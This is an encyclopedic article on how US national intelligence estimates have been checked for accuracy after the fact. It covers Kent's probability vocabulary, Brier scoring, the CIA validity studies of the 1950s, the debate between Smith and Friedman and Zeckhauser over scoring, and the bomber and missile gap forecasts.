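# Retrospective accuracy reviews of long-range national intelligence estimates

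## What a national estimate is and how it can be judged years later

A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) is a joint written judgment by the US intelligence agencies on a foreign question, such as how strong a rival's forces are, what a government will probably do next, or where an economy is heading. The agencies have produced NIEs since late 1950. Many look only months ahead, but others are long-range, which here means that they make forecasts for about five years or more after the time of writing. Since 1997, a related series of public reports, *Global Trends*, has looked about twenty years ahead.

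A retrospective review is any attempt to check a national estimate against what has since become known. Officials have done these reviews to improve their work, politicians and their advisers have done them to win arguments about weapons and money, and scholars have done them to find out how far ahead anyone can predict events.

### How the agencies agree on a text

General Walter Bedell Smith took over the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in October 1950, after its analysts had failed to foresee the Korean War. He created the Office of National Estimates to draft national estimates. Sherman Kent, a Yale historian, ran the office from 1952 to 1967. It produced more than 1,500 estimates before William Colby, then Director of Central Intelligence, abolished it in 1973. The abolition came at the end of what *Breaking the ONE* (2022) describes as a debate over the estimates that had run since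 1960. The National Intelligence Council (NIC) has overseen the estimates since 1979.

In Kent's day an estimate began with a request, usually from the National Security Council or a department and occasionally from the president. The office then wrote terms of reference, a list of questions the paper should answer, including any that might prove unanswerable. Researchers in the State Department, the armed services and elsewhere sent in written contributions. The office's staff wrote a draft, a board of senior officials revised it, and representatives of the agencies reviewed it paragraph by paragraph. The agency chiefs then settled the final text at a meeting chaired by the Director of Central Intelligence. An ordinary estimate took six to eight weeks, and the major papers on Soviet forces often took six to eight months. The fastest was a paper on the Suez crisis of November 1956, which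 one man drafted in half an hour and the chiefs cleared before midnight.

The Director decided the final text, even when most of the other chiefs disagreed, but they could set out their own views in dissenting footnotes. That right kept the main text from becoming a compromise nobody could object to. It also let each service defend its interests. A large army would have had little to do in a war that turned nuclear at once, for example, and Army intelligence dissented when the estimators judged that Moscow probably would not fight a long conventional war without using nuclear weapons.

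A dissent is valuable to a later reviewer whatever its motive, because it is a second judgment made on the same day from much the same evidence. It also means the reviewer can't sensibly ask whether the agencies as a group were right, since one of them formally disagreed with the rest.

The modern procedure is similar. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates*, a 2011 briefing for members of Congress, one or more analysts draft the text, senior officials from all the agencies coordinate it, and the agency heads and the Director of National Intelligence formally consider it. By law the NIC includes alternate views whenever it considers them appropriate. The approved paper goes to the president, senior policymakers and the two congressional intelligence committees. John McLaughlin, a deputy director of the CIA who had been in charge of the process, told the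 staff of the 9/11 Commission that negotiation waters the judgments down. If so, it also makes them harder to check, because a vaguer judgment is consistent with more outcomes.

The process is under strain. *Exclusive-US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, 2026) reported that the CIA stopped co-authoring assessments with the NIC in 2025 and that the council's output had slowed. A CIA spokeswoman replied that the agency "participates fully", and an official at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) said the number of assessments remained close to its historical trend.

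### How Global Trends differs

An NIE is normally secret, and it commits the Director of National Intelligence to its conclusions. The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends* was public and did not commit the Director. The council published an edition every four years, timed for the start of a presidential term, and looked two decades ahead. In its foreword, the 2021 edition states that it gives the council's own perspective, not the official, coordinated view of the intelligence agencies. For that edition, the council consulted academics, business leaders, civil society groups and high school students.

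Global Trends 2040, published in 2021, also took a different form. It starts with broad forces such as demography and technology, where it claims reasonable confidence in its projections. It then considers how people and states might respond, and ends with five scenarios for the world in 2040, which are not intended as predictions. Because none of the five is presented as the expected outcome, the scenarios cannot be wrong in the way that a missile forecast can, and a reviewer in 2040 will have to look for testable claims in the chapters on trends.

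The 2021 edition may be the last, because in 2025 ODNI closed the Strategic Futures Group, the NIC unit that wrote the series. In its *Fact Sheet*, ODNI accuses the group of pushing a partisan agenda and says the draft of the next edition violated professional standards. But former officials told The New York Times that the draft's treatment of climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*.

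### Three kinds of statement

Estimates combine very different kinds of claims. Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* illustrates this with an officer giving a briefing on a reconnaissance flight. The officer first points to a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway, which the camera has recorded. He then says it is "almost certainly" a military airfield, which is a judgment about something people on the ground already know. Finally, he suggests that the country will probably lengthen the runways and make the field part of its system of bomber bases. Nobody may know this yet, because the country's leaders may not have decided.

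An estimate's statements about what has already been photographed need no review. A reviewer does best to sort the other statements by the evidence that could show whether they were true.

**A hidden present fact.** An estimate may address a fact that already exists but is hidden, such as the current size of the Soviet economy. The usual measure is gross national product (GNP), the total value of what a country's residents produce in a year. The goods had already been produced when the analysts wrote, so an answer of some kind existed. Reviewers could settle the question later if they had honest records and agreed on how to value goods that nobody sold on a free market. If the records are false or nobody kept them, the question may never be settled.

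A reviewer can check a forecast of a quantity, such as "in five years the Soviet Union will have 400 ICBMs" (land-based ballistic missiles of intercontinental range), against a count for the target date. The forecast and the count must cover the same thing, since launchers ready to fire and launchers under construction give different totals. The count is usually a later American estimate too, based on better photographs. If the forecast was a range, the reviewer should also consider its width, because a wider range is more likely to include the actual number.

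Some estimates judge intentions or trends. In March 1951, for example, the agencies wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". No attack came, but the judgment may still have been sound, since a serious possibility often does not come true. Soviet archives might show whether Stalin ever planned an invasion, but they would not show what odds the agencies meant by "serious possibility".

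The authors did not know either. A few days after the estimate appeared, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Kent what "serious possibility" meant. Kent answered that he personally put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the man, who had read the phrase as much lower. Kent then polled his own board. One member had been thinking of a 20 percent chance and another of 80, with the rest in between, and all of them had approved the same sentence. With a colleague, Max Foster, he drew up a table to fix the vocabulary:

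| Phrase | Chance of happening |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

Kent and Foster used "possible", with no adjective in front of it, for things that might happen but whose odds nobody could estimate. Colleagues whom Kent nicknamed the "poets" thought the scheme gave language a false precision, and he never got it adopted as a rule. According to *Review War and Chance*, a book review in the CIA's professional journal, tables of this kind are now routine in estimates but spread only after the agencies adopted common analytic standards in 2007. Anyone who wants numerical odds from the Cold War estimates has to guess what odds the wording was meant to convey.

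### Who reviews, and what they can see

The analysts who wrote an estimate are the first who can review it. They know what they meant by a phrase, which sources they trusted and what they cut from the draft. But they are judging their own work, and they tend to do it early, often because the next estimate on the same subject is due, before much of a ten-year forecast can have come true or failed. The agencies ran a programme of such reviews, called "validity studies", between 1955 and 1962. It left Abbot Smith, Kent's deputy, doubting that anyone could usefully score estimates for accuracy.

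An outside panel is not defending its own work, and members with security clearances can read the secret evidence as well as the conclusions. But whoever chooses the members may want a particular answer. The best-known case is Team B, a group of outsiders whom the CIA invited in 1976 to challenge its reading of Soviet strategic forces. *Breaking the ONE* notes that most observers, then and since, have regarded the exercise as a way to appease opponents of the SALT II arms control talks. Congressional committees have also set up reviews, whose staff and members had political interests of their own.

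A third method compares numerical forecasts with the counts that intelligence agencies later made for the same dates. Government analysts or outside scholars can do the comparison, and any reader can check the arithmetic. It works best where the agencies forecast the same quantity every year, as they did for Soviet strategic weapons, because a series of forecasts can show whether the errors are mostly in one direction. The figures alone do not show why a forecast was right or wrong. For example, an analyst who expects too many missiles of one type and too few of another may still forecast the total correctly.

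Historians judge an estimate last and with the most evidence, because they may be able to read both the American estimate and the papers of the government it was about. Only they have much hope of establishing whether a judgment about that government's intentions was right. Their work on the Soviet estimates depended on a promise that Robert Gates, then Director of Central Intelligence, made in February 1992 to review for release all estimates on the Soviet Union that were at least ten years old. The CIA released several hundred by 1993 and another 80, on strategic forces and with some passages removed, in November 1994. *Intentions and Capabilities* (Steury, 1996) collects 41 papers on strategic forces. To save space, it gives many of them only as summaries and extracts, which focus more on the future than the full texts did. The full texts also contained a great deal of detail on existing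 forces, so a historian who relied on the book alone would overestimate how much of their time the estimators spent on forecasting.

Statistical scoring is the newest approach. The scorer breaks a text into separate claims, each with a date and a probability, and then looks up what happened. This requires a large number of resolved judgments, meaning ones that later evidence has shown to be true or false, but no access to secret sources and no view about why the authors thought as they did. Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat made scoring easier by experimenting with numbers in its assessments, as *Review War and Chance* mentions.

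### Calibration, the Brier score and hindsight bias

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 75 percent chance and about 75 of them occur, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. A single forecast cannot be well or badly calibrated, unless its author claimed certainty and was wrong.

The Brier score grades forecasts one at a time and then averages them. Count an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not, subtract this from the stated probability, and square the difference. Lower is better. Here are three invented forecasts:

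| Forecast | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government falls within five years | 0.9 | happened (1) | 0.01 |
| A new bomber enters service | 0.7 | did not happen (0) | 0.49 |
| Two allies break off relations | 0.2 | did not happen (0) | 0.04 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.54, and dividing by three gives a Brier score of 0.18. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and one who answered 50 percent every time would score 0.25. Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If the government had survived, the first forecast alone would have added 0.81 to the sum.

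A forecaster can be well calibrated while knowing very little. If thirty of a hundred possible coups will happen, someone who gives each a 30 percent chance is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21, without indicating which governments are at greater risk. Scores are comparable only between people who answered the same questions, because easy questions lower everybody's score.

The Yugoslav estimate shows how much a score depends on how words are translated into odds. Although all three had signed the same sentence, the board member who had 20 percent in mind would score 0.04, Kent with his 65 percent about 0.42, and the member at 80 percent 0.64, since no attack came.

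Long-range forecasts are also harder to judge because few twenty-year forecasts have reached their end dates, and those that have often depend on the same assumptions. An analyst who assumed in 1985 that the Soviet Union would still exist in 2000 might have based fifty forecasts on that assumption, and a reviewer who scored them as fifty misses would be counting one mistake fifty times.

Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable once it is known, affects every kind of review. In September 1962 Kent's office issued an estimate arguing that Soviet offensive missiles in Cuba were unlikely. John McCone, the Director of Central Intelligence, disregarded his analysts' advice and pressed for reconnaissance flights, which found the missiles. The introduction to *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* (1994), a collection of Kent's essays, ranks the estimate among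 the worst blunders in the history of American intelligence. Reviewers today know which reports to look for in the files, so to be fair they have to consider how the full set looked to analysts in September. The bias can also favor an estimate's authors, because a vague line about "growing strains" can look like a prediction after a government has fallen.

A partial remedy is to have one person turn the text into testable claims and assign odds to them before another person looks up the outcomes. This works for obscure events but hardly helps with the collapse of the Soviet Union, because everyone who might do the coding already knows the outcome.

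## The estimators' own reviews, 1955 to 1972

Outsiders often asked Sherman Kent for his office's "batting average", meaning how often its estimates were right. Kent thought no question was more legitimate or harder to answer. Between 1955 and 1962, the agencies tried to answer it by reviewing more than 200 of their own estimates.

### How the validity studies worked

The agencies had been writing "postmortems" on their estimates since 1952. A postmortem listed gaps in the information behind an estimate so that collectors and researchers could try to fill them. It did not assess whether the judgments were right. On 26 April 1955 the agency chiefs, meeting as the Intelligence Advisory Committee, agreed to add a second review, the validity study. Reviewers would wait, usually six months to a year, and then compare the estimate with what had happened since.

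Under the detailed procedure, whenever an estimate was due for revision, each contributing agency submitted a critique of the old version along with its material for the new one. Kent's board combined the critiques and cleared the result with the agencies' representatives, so the board and agencies that had produced the estimate negotiated over its evaluation much as they had over its text. The board or any agency could also start a study at another time, which allowed for reviews of estimates that were seldom revised.

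Some reviews covered recent estimates. The Intelligence Advisory Committee's *Validity Study of NIE 51-57* (1958), for example, examined an eleven-month-old estimate on economic crisis in India.

Reviewers finished four studies in 1955, 26 in 1956, 28 in 1957 and about 16 a year after that. Counts of the total range from nearly 150 to 156, but the yearly figures add up to about 140. The length of the programme is also unclear. Kent recalled that it lasted almost three years, and its numbered series of papers stops in September 1958, but the latest known study dates from June 1962.

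Most studies had a one- or two-page summary with no percentages. Reviewers generally chose among three verdicts: the judgments were valid, they were flawed, or it was too early or too difficult to tell. Nobody has found a written standard for telling a valid judgment from a flawed one, and some reviewers settled for "partially correct". This left room for leniency. In 1959 the reviewers of an estimate on Soviet science conceded that it had missed specific developments, but wrote that this "in no way affected the validity of the main estimates".

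### What the reviewers found

The reviewers found most estimates valid or largely correct. For instance, the agencies had judged that Franco could keep power in Spain and that his opponents would grow more restless but stay weak, and this had proved correct so far.

A review made before the end of the period an estimate covered could itself be wrong. In mid-1959 reviewers approved most of the judgments in a 1958 estimate on Communist China that looked ahead to 1962, but they thought its forecasts of economic growth "too conservative". China was then in the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign for rapid industrialization, and inflated production figures hid the beginnings of a famine. By 1963 a writer in the CIA's professional journal was trying to explain why Western intelligence had gone "so awry" on the Chinese economy.

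The clearest failure concerned Algeria, where France was fighting a nationalist revolt. In 1956 the agencies had put the chance of a settlement within twelve months at somewhat better than even. No settlement came, and in August 1957 the reviewers called this the most important judgment in the estimate and said it was incorrect. They explained the error by saying that the analysts had overrated France's willingness to face the realities in Algeria, had not expected Guy Mollet's government to move to the right on the issue, and had not foreseen the Suez expedition or the burst of French nationalism that followed.

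A single miss at roughly even odds is weak evidence of bad judgment. At 55 percent, the forecast would have a Brier score of 0.30, slightly worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50 percent. But the war lasted until 1962, and the reviewers' first reason suggests that the estimated probability was too high from the start.

In other cases the reviewers could not reach a verdict. A June 1955 estimate on the growth of nuclear arsenals dealt largely with slow changes in attitude, which nobody could yet measure, and with situations that had not arisen. According to the *Validity Study of NIE 11-6-54* (1957), firm evidence on Soviet guided missiles was still extremely meager, and a comparison with the agencies' newer missile estimate was "not a sound basis" for judging the old one. Kent recalled that all too often he could compare an old estimate only with another estimate.

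American policy also affected the accuracy of the estimates. In 1955 the agencies had suggested that Brazil would move further to the left. It stayed on a moderate course, which the reviewers attributed partly to the American decision to send substantial economic aid.

### The long reviews of the Soviet Union and India

Abbot Smith, Kent's deputy, wrote the most ambitious study. In 1958 he reread all the estimates on the Soviet Union that the office had produced from late 1950 through 1957, more than 80 in total. He began by admitting that the task had proved "in many respects to be impossible". He thought the great majority of the judgments were sound, but asked readers to take words such as "right" and "accurate" provisionally, because anyone could be perfectly sure in only comparatively few cases.

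Smith identified "three truly serious" errors:

- The agencies wholly failed to foresee how Soviet policy, especially foreign policy, would change after Stalin died in 1953, and for a long time they did not adequately recognize the change.
- They gave no hint that upheavals like those of late 1956 in Eastern Europe were possible.
- They did not foresee the Soviet Union's entry into Middle Eastern politics in late 1955.

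He traced the most important mistakes, all of them political, to "resistance to the idea that change and development would occur" in the Soviet bloc. Yet he saw no recurring tendency that the office could correct. The shorter studies give his diagnosis some support, since reviewers often blamed errors on a failure to weigh nationalism and popular unrest.

But the diagnosis depends on which errors a reviewer notices. People remember an uprising that nobody predicted longer than a predicted one that never happened, so a list of the worst mistakes will overrepresent missed change. In Algeria the agencies had made the opposite error by expecting a settlement. To show that analysts generally underrated change, Smith would also have had to count the false alarms.

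In May 1961 another, unidentified reviewer completed a similar study of the estimates on India from 1951 to 1960 and judged their record good. The reviewer met the same obstacles as Smith. Some forecasts might have been good when the agencies made them, but US policy changed sharply after the estimates, or "perhaps even because of" them, and the predicted events never happened.

The programme faded away in 1962. The CIA has released no paper that explains why, but Kent later wrote that his office was dismayed that it had not done a more convincing job and was "much relieved" when the chiefs let the studies lapse.

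### The estimates of 1967, five years later

In 1972 Richard Helms, then Director of Central Intelligence, asked for a review of the main estimates from 1967, hoping that five years would make their accuracy easier to judge. The office had issued 67 estimates and more than 80 memoranda in 1967. The CIA's *1967's Estimative Record* (1972) concentrates on about twenty of the estimates and mostly leaves out minor judgments and those the reviewers could not readily evaluate.

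The reviewers thought the broad judgments had held up well. The agencies had expected China to stay tense and unstable under Mao but to hold together, which the reviewers remembered as a fairly bold view during the Cultural Revolution. Forecasts of specific Soviet forces were "more chancy". Analysts had often predicted too few weapons but had also expected Soviet technology to advance faster than it did.

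In November 1967 the agencies judged that Communist military strength in South Vietnam was declining, and the reviewers agreed that it had been. But the estimate ended by describing Hanoi as resigned to a long war of attrition, and two months later the Tet offensive began, with attacks across South Vietnam. In April 1967 the agencies had warned that Arab rivalries could set off a large war with Israel, but they thought the chances were good that the threat of great-power intervention would keep restraining both sides. The Six-Day War began less than two months later, after what the reviewers called a series of miscalculations by the Soviets, the Arabs and the Israelis.

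The reviewers found forecasts for two or three years ahead more reliable than those for three to ten. In the main estimate on Soviet foreign policy, the agencies had stressed Moscow's caution, which fairly described its policy in 1968 and 1969 but not the more vigorous policy that followed. Some judgments could not yet be tested. One estimate dealt with what would happen after the death of the Ethiopian emperor Haile Selassie, who was still alive in 1972. Another covered foreign reactions to three kinds of unilateral US withdrawal from Europe, none of which Washington had tried.

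The reviewers asked whether the estimators had identified the major forces at work. They gave no overall score but found no serious deficiencies. That is a generous verdict on a year in which the estimators had given no real warning of either the Six-Day War or Tet. *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* (Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, 2010) warns against relying on reviews of this kind. It reports that experts in other complex fields who assess themselves only by critical review frequently draw lessons that measurement shows to be wrong.

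Later in the 1970s the agencies tried keeping a running score of their political estimates for one year. Half of the predicted events never resolved. In many of the other cases, the event had happened but not quite as described, or it had been nearly certain to happen anyway. A 1980 report on the estimates called the exercise "futile". The same report estimated that 75 to 80 percent of the general political judgments in estimates up to the 1960s had proved right. That figure means little without some idea of how difficult the judgments were.

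### Smith's argument against keeping score

By then Smith (1969) had already argued, in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, that a complete and objective audit was impossible, and that even a successful one would not be a fair measure of how good the estimates were. The most detailed reply is *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, by a political scientist and an economist, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014). They argue that the agencies could score their estimates without changing how they write them.

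Smith's first objection to scoring the estimates was the amount of work. The office had issued 1,200 to 1,500 estimates since 1950, and he reckoned that a scorer would have to scan at least 25,000 judgments. Friedman and Zeckhauser answer that four people, each evaluating one judgment a day, would work faster than new judgments arrived. This is slightly optimistic, because 25,000 judgments over nineteen years is about 1,300 a year, and four people who took weekends and holidays off would evaluate about 1,000. But six people could keep up, and scoring only a sample would take fewer, so the objection fails.

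Smith also wrote that most of the judgments were easy. Even if 95 percent turned out right, the result would mean about as much as a major league team's batting average against a sandlot scrub team. Some estimates that won high praise gave him little satisfaction because they had been too easy or merely lucky. Some difficult ones that failed still grieved him, although as far as he knew no senior reader had noticed. A scorer could limit the count to important judgments, but people would disagree about which ones to include.

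Friedman and Zeckhauser accept that forecasters score better on easy questions. Someone who forecasts whether the top card of a shuffled deck is an ace can get a Brier score as low as about 0.07, while the best score on coin tosses is 0.25. They suggest comparing analysts who work on similar subjects. Raters could also judge in advance how predictable and important each question is.

Advance rating would deal with much of the problem for new estimates, but it would miss assumptions that nobody thinks to question. Smith imagined a sentence from 1958 that began, "Since no change is to be expected in the Sino-Soviet relationship". Hardly anyone in 1958 would have picked out that clause for rating, but it would have looked like a gross error within a few years, once the Soviet Union and China had split.

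Some judgments cannot be checked. If analysts write that a foreign leader is in serious trouble and nothing happens, the leader may have survived the trouble or never been in any. If they predict how other countries would respond to an American move that Washington never makes, the prediction cannot be tested. Friedman and Zeckhauser concede that some judgments can never be checked, especially those about what leaders think, but they reply that hospitals record survival rates even though they cannot easily track every aspect of care. They also cite a study in which scorers could use 1,943 of 2,897 forecasts, so enough judgments may be checkable to be useful.

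However, the judgments that can be scored are not a representative sample of all the judgments. Officials often want a conditional forecast because they are deciding whether to act, and if they decide against acting because of the forecast, it can't be scored. This part of Smith's argument still holds, and it limits what scores can cover. Smith also asked how far the actual count must be from a forecast of 500 missiles before the forecast is wrong. A scorer can handle this by recording the size of the error.

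The estimates' wording also made them hard to score. If the agencies called something "possible" and it happened, they were right, but so many things are possible that they may have deserved no credit. If they wrote "probably" and it did not happen, it was unclear whether a scorer should mark them 60 percent wrong. Friedman and Zeckhauser would judge many forecasts together. A scorer can check whether events the analysts called "likely" happened more often than those they called "unlikely", without assigning numbers to either word. To calculate a Brier score, a scorer can set "likely" at about 65 percent, or at 69 percent, the average interpretation of the word across 20 studies.

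This works well for estimates written in a standard vocabulary, but the older texts are harder. Smith took "probable" to mean 60 or 65 percent, while Kent's table gives 75, and a bare "possible" has no number. A forecast also needs a date. Friedman and Zeckhauser contrast two invented predictions that Bashar al-Assad would probably lose power in Syria, one "soon" and the other by the end of 2015. Assad fell in December 2024, so the dated prediction would have been a clear miss, but people could still argue about whether "soon" was right.

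Smith also thought that much of an estimate's message lay in the text as a whole. He pointed out that in the September 1962 estimate on Cuba, the drafters never wrote that the Soviet Union would "probably" not send offensive missiles, but they left the unmistakable impression that it would not. Robert Kennedy later described the paper as reaching that conclusion "without reservation". Smith thought an estimate could be basically correct even if many of its statements proved false, and vice versa.

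Friedman and Zeckhauser propose that analysts enter their key judgments in a database, with odds, whenever they submit a report. The drafters of the Cuban estimate would then have had to decide how unlikely they thought the missiles were. The record would not show whether they had chosen the right facts or explained Soviet motives well, and Friedman and Zeckhauser treat accuracy as only one part of quality. Smith was right that a score cannot determine how good an estimate is, but it can show how accurate the estimate's forecasts were.

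The last difficulty is that an estimate can change the outcome it predicts. Smith imagined an event that really had a 60 percent chance of happening, but that US officials prevented after reading the estimate. He could not say whether the forecast would then be right or wrong. Friedman and Zeckhauser do not discuss this problem.

The CIA reviewers of 1972 wrote that, in theory, the best estimate is one that proves wrong because it persuaded policymakers to head off the danger, though they thought such cases very rare. They saw a more complicated example in the arms race. The agencies had estimated that by 1972 the Soviet Union could deploy missiles with several separately aimed warheads, accurate enough to threaten American missile silos. US officials used this estimate to justify putting missile defences around the silos, and that decision probably helped persuade the Soviet Union to accept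 limits on such defences. In 1984 Helene Boatner, who ran the CIA's product evaluation staff, similarly argued that the "missile gap" of the late 1950s had led to an American build-up and then a faster Soviet one.

A scorer could treat each forecast as conditional on American policy, but many would then count as forecasts whose conditions were never met. The problem probably grows with the horizon, since a ten-year forecast gives Washington ten years to respond. This objection has held up best, though it does not apply to estimates of hidden present facts, which later policy cannot change.

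Smith nevertheless made his own tally in reply to Senator Thomas Dodd, who had criticized the agencies' record in a speech on missile defence on 1 August 1969. Smith listed major Soviet weapons since 1950 and concluded that the agencies had forecast every important one before it appeared. One impressive entry is the October 1954 forecast that a Soviet ICBM would be ready for series production around 1963, or 1960 at the earliest. The first entered service in 1960.

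Other entries count as successes only on a generous reading. In October 1953 the agencies wrote that the Soviet Union could develop an anti-aircraft missile of its own design by 1955, but missiles based on a German design went into service around Moscow in 1953. The forecast of heavy bombers rested on a single aircraft, sighted in 1951 and never seen again. Smith also left out weapons that the agencies had expected but that never appeared, and almost any forecaster looks good when false alarms are left out.

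### Accuracy reviews since 2004

After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken estimates of Iraq's weapons, Congress required by law that finished intelligence be reviewed. Zulauf explains in *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis* that the 2004 intelligence reform law requires analysis to be timely, objective and independent of political considerations, to draw on all available sources and to follow proper analytic methods. According to *Transforming Analysis*, a first-hand account of the reforms, the law gave officials a mandate to improve analysis but did not specify how.

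The U.S. Code (2021) lists what a review should examine, including whether analysts used all available sources, described those sources' reliability and expressed uncertainty properly, but the list does not include whether the forecasts came true. It also requires the Director of National Intelligence to brief the congressional intelligence committees on the findings by 1 December each year. ODNI staff evaluate hundreds of products against the analytic standards, survey thousands of analysts and managers, and interview hundreds of senior readers.

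The agencies added accuracy to their own standards in 2007, warning that reviewers can establish it only afterwards and only if someone has collected the necessary information. Friedman and Zeckhauser object to listing it among the rules of good method. Good method may well lead to accurate estimates, but finding out requires measuring the two separately. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, had called the agencies' reliance on method a "massive institutional bet".

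By 2016, ODNI had spent about three years putting more resources into checking the key judgments in the products it reviewed. That December, Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA, said that the CIA also tracked its judgments and that the results looked more like baseball fielding percentages than batting averages. Professional fielders handle about 98 percent of their chances without error. The CIA's record may therefore be remarkable, or its analysts may mostly have been answering easy questions. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the agencies have not published the questions or the scores.

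Tetlock and Mellers wanted Democrats and Republicans to agree on measures of accuracy transparent enough to reassure both parties that nobody had politicized the estimates. The most prominent recent review did not use such measures. The CIA (2026) announced on 20 February that its director, John Ratcliffe, had ordered 19 products retracted or substantially revised. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, whose members the president appoints, had selected them after reviewing hundreds. The stated reasons were poor analytic method and a lack of political independence, not inaccuracy.

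The CIA released three of the reports, which came from the Obama, first Trump and Biden administrations. Lyngaas (2026) reported in *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards* that they dealt with LGBT activists in the Middle East, women in white violent extremism, and contraception during the COVID-19 pandemic. Stabile examined the extremism report in *Pulling Reports Playing Politics*, found its analysis strong, and attributed its withdrawal to the administration's political agenda.

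## Forecasts of Soviet missile and bomber numbers, 1955 to 1971

Weapons forecasts are easier to score than most of the judgments Smith worried about, because they can be compared with later American intelligence counts. Garthoff, who had worked in the Office of National Estimates, made this comparison for the Cold War estimates in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, and the table uses his figures. The missile figures are for launchers ready to fire and exclude missiles in storage. Medium- and intermediate-range missiles could reach Europe and much of Asia from Soviet territory, but not the United States.

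| Date of estimate | Weapon | Forecast | Later count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955–57 | Heavy bombers | 700–800 | Never more than 150, plus 50 tankers |
| 1954–early 1957 | Jet medium bombers | About 700 by 1958 | More than 1,400 by 1960 |
| December 1957 | ICBMs | Up to 500 by mid-1961 | 4 |
| August 1960 | ICBMs | Up to 700 by mid-1963 | 209 (level from 1963 to 1965) |
| June 1961 | ICBMs | Up to 400 by mid-1964 | 209 |
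| 1960 | Medium- and intermediate-range missiles | 250 by mid-1961, then steady | 709 in 1964 |
| October 1963 | ICBMs | 400–700 by 1969 | 858 |
| October 1964 | ICBMs | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | ICBMs | 500–800 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1966 | ICBMs | 800–1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 |

Until 1961, the agencies forecast far too many Soviet weapons that could reach the United States and far too few that could reach only its allies. From 1963, they forecast too few Soviet ICBMs.

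### The bomber gap

At a Moscow air display in 1955, the Soviet air force flew ten new long-range jet bombers, which Western analysts called Bisons, past the reviewing stand. The same ten apparently came round again in a different formation, so observers thought they had seen at least twenty. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, analysts assumed that twenty in the air meant up to forty in service. A second heavy bomber, the propeller-driven Bear, appeared that July. These sightings set off the "bomber gap", the fear that the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States in heavy bombers.

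The miscount explains only a little of the error. In March 1956 the agencies thought that the Soviet Union had about 75 heavy bombers, and they expected it to have 700 by mid-1959. They based the predicted increase largely on what they thought Soviet leaders ought to want. They reasoned that Moscow would insist on being able to attack American nuclear forces and would have to rely on aircraft until its missiles were ready, so it would make a substantial effort to build bombers. They also judged that Soviet factories could produce the aircraft. They admitted in the estimate's foreword that the evidence was incomplete and that they could not say "with confidence" that the Soviet Union would have such a force.

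In January 1957 intelligence analysts raised the forecast to 800 heavy bombers by mid-1960. Army intelligence dissented, pointing out that the Soviet Union was building two or three Bisons a month and would need to build more than ten to reach that number. The Army preferred a range of 420 to 800, with the low end assuming that production continued at the current rate. That was a sounder way to forecast, but even 420 was nearly three times the force the Soviet Union eventually had, because production slowed and then almost stopped.

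The agencies also based some estimates on a doubtful number. In 1957 they calculated that 500 Bisons would need about 350 tanker aircraft to refuel them in flight. They doubted that the Soviet Union would have that many tankers by 1960 but still expected about 150, and it never had more than about 70.

The U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, began flying over the Soviet Union in 1956 and photographed its aircraft factories. CIA analysts used the photographs and other technical intelligence to estimate how many bombers the Soviet Union had built. By the spring of 1958 the total was about 85 Bisons and 50 to 60 Bears. The agencies now forecast 100 to 200 heavy bombers and tankers for mid-1960, which was about right.

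The forecast for medium bombers was too low, though perhaps by less than the table suggests. In 1956 and 1957 the agencies forecast 700 Badgers, the main type, for Long Range Aviation, the Soviet strategic bomber force. In February 1960 they counted 1,050 Badgers there, so the forecast was a third too low. The count is more than twice the forecast only if it includes the roughly 410 other Badgers in naval and tactical units.

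### The missile gap

In March 1957 the agencies had no direct evidence that the Soviet Union was developing an ICBM, but they correctly estimated that it could have one ready in 1960 or 1961. The Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August and launched Sputnik in October. In December the agencies changed their estimate to between mid-1958 and mid-1959, which was less accurate. They had learned that the missile could fly, but still knew almost nothing about how many the Soviet Union planned to build.

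The December estimate is the source of the best-known error in the record, 500 missiles against an actual four. The comparison is not quite fair, because the agencies wrote that the Soviet Union *could* have 100 ICBMs about a year after the first ones entered service, and 500 after two or at most three years. When they repeated the calculation in August 1958, they added that they had chosen both numbers arbitrarily to illustrate Soviet capacity and were not predicting a stockpile. But they did believe that Moscow wanted a sizeable force as soon as practicable, so a reader could easily have taken 500 as a warning of what was coming.

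The February 1960 estimate is a better test because the agencies said what they thought was probable. They still had no direct evidence of how the Soviet Union planned to deploy the missiles or what its launch sites would look like, so they approached the question in two ways.

The agencies first calculated how many missiles on launchers the Soviet Union would need to be highly confident of severely damaging American bomber bases, command posts and unprotected missile sites in 1961. The answer was 225 if the missiles performed as well as the evidence allowed, and 470 if they performed as badly as it allowed. Adding the protected missile sites and naval bases raised these figures to 480 and 1,340. The agencies saw no sign of the crash programme that 480 missiles would require, and concluded that Moscow probably wanted a smaller force, large enough to deter an attack or to strike first if one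 seemed imminent.

The agencies then estimated what Soviet industry could deliver. If one assembly plant built up to 15 missiles a month and crews completed up to nine launchers a month, the Soviets would have 140 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961. A second plant, with more launchers to match, would raise that to 200. The forecast range of 140 to 200 therefore reflected little more than uncertainty about whether a second plant existed. It did not account for the possibility that the Soviets would choose to build very few missiles.

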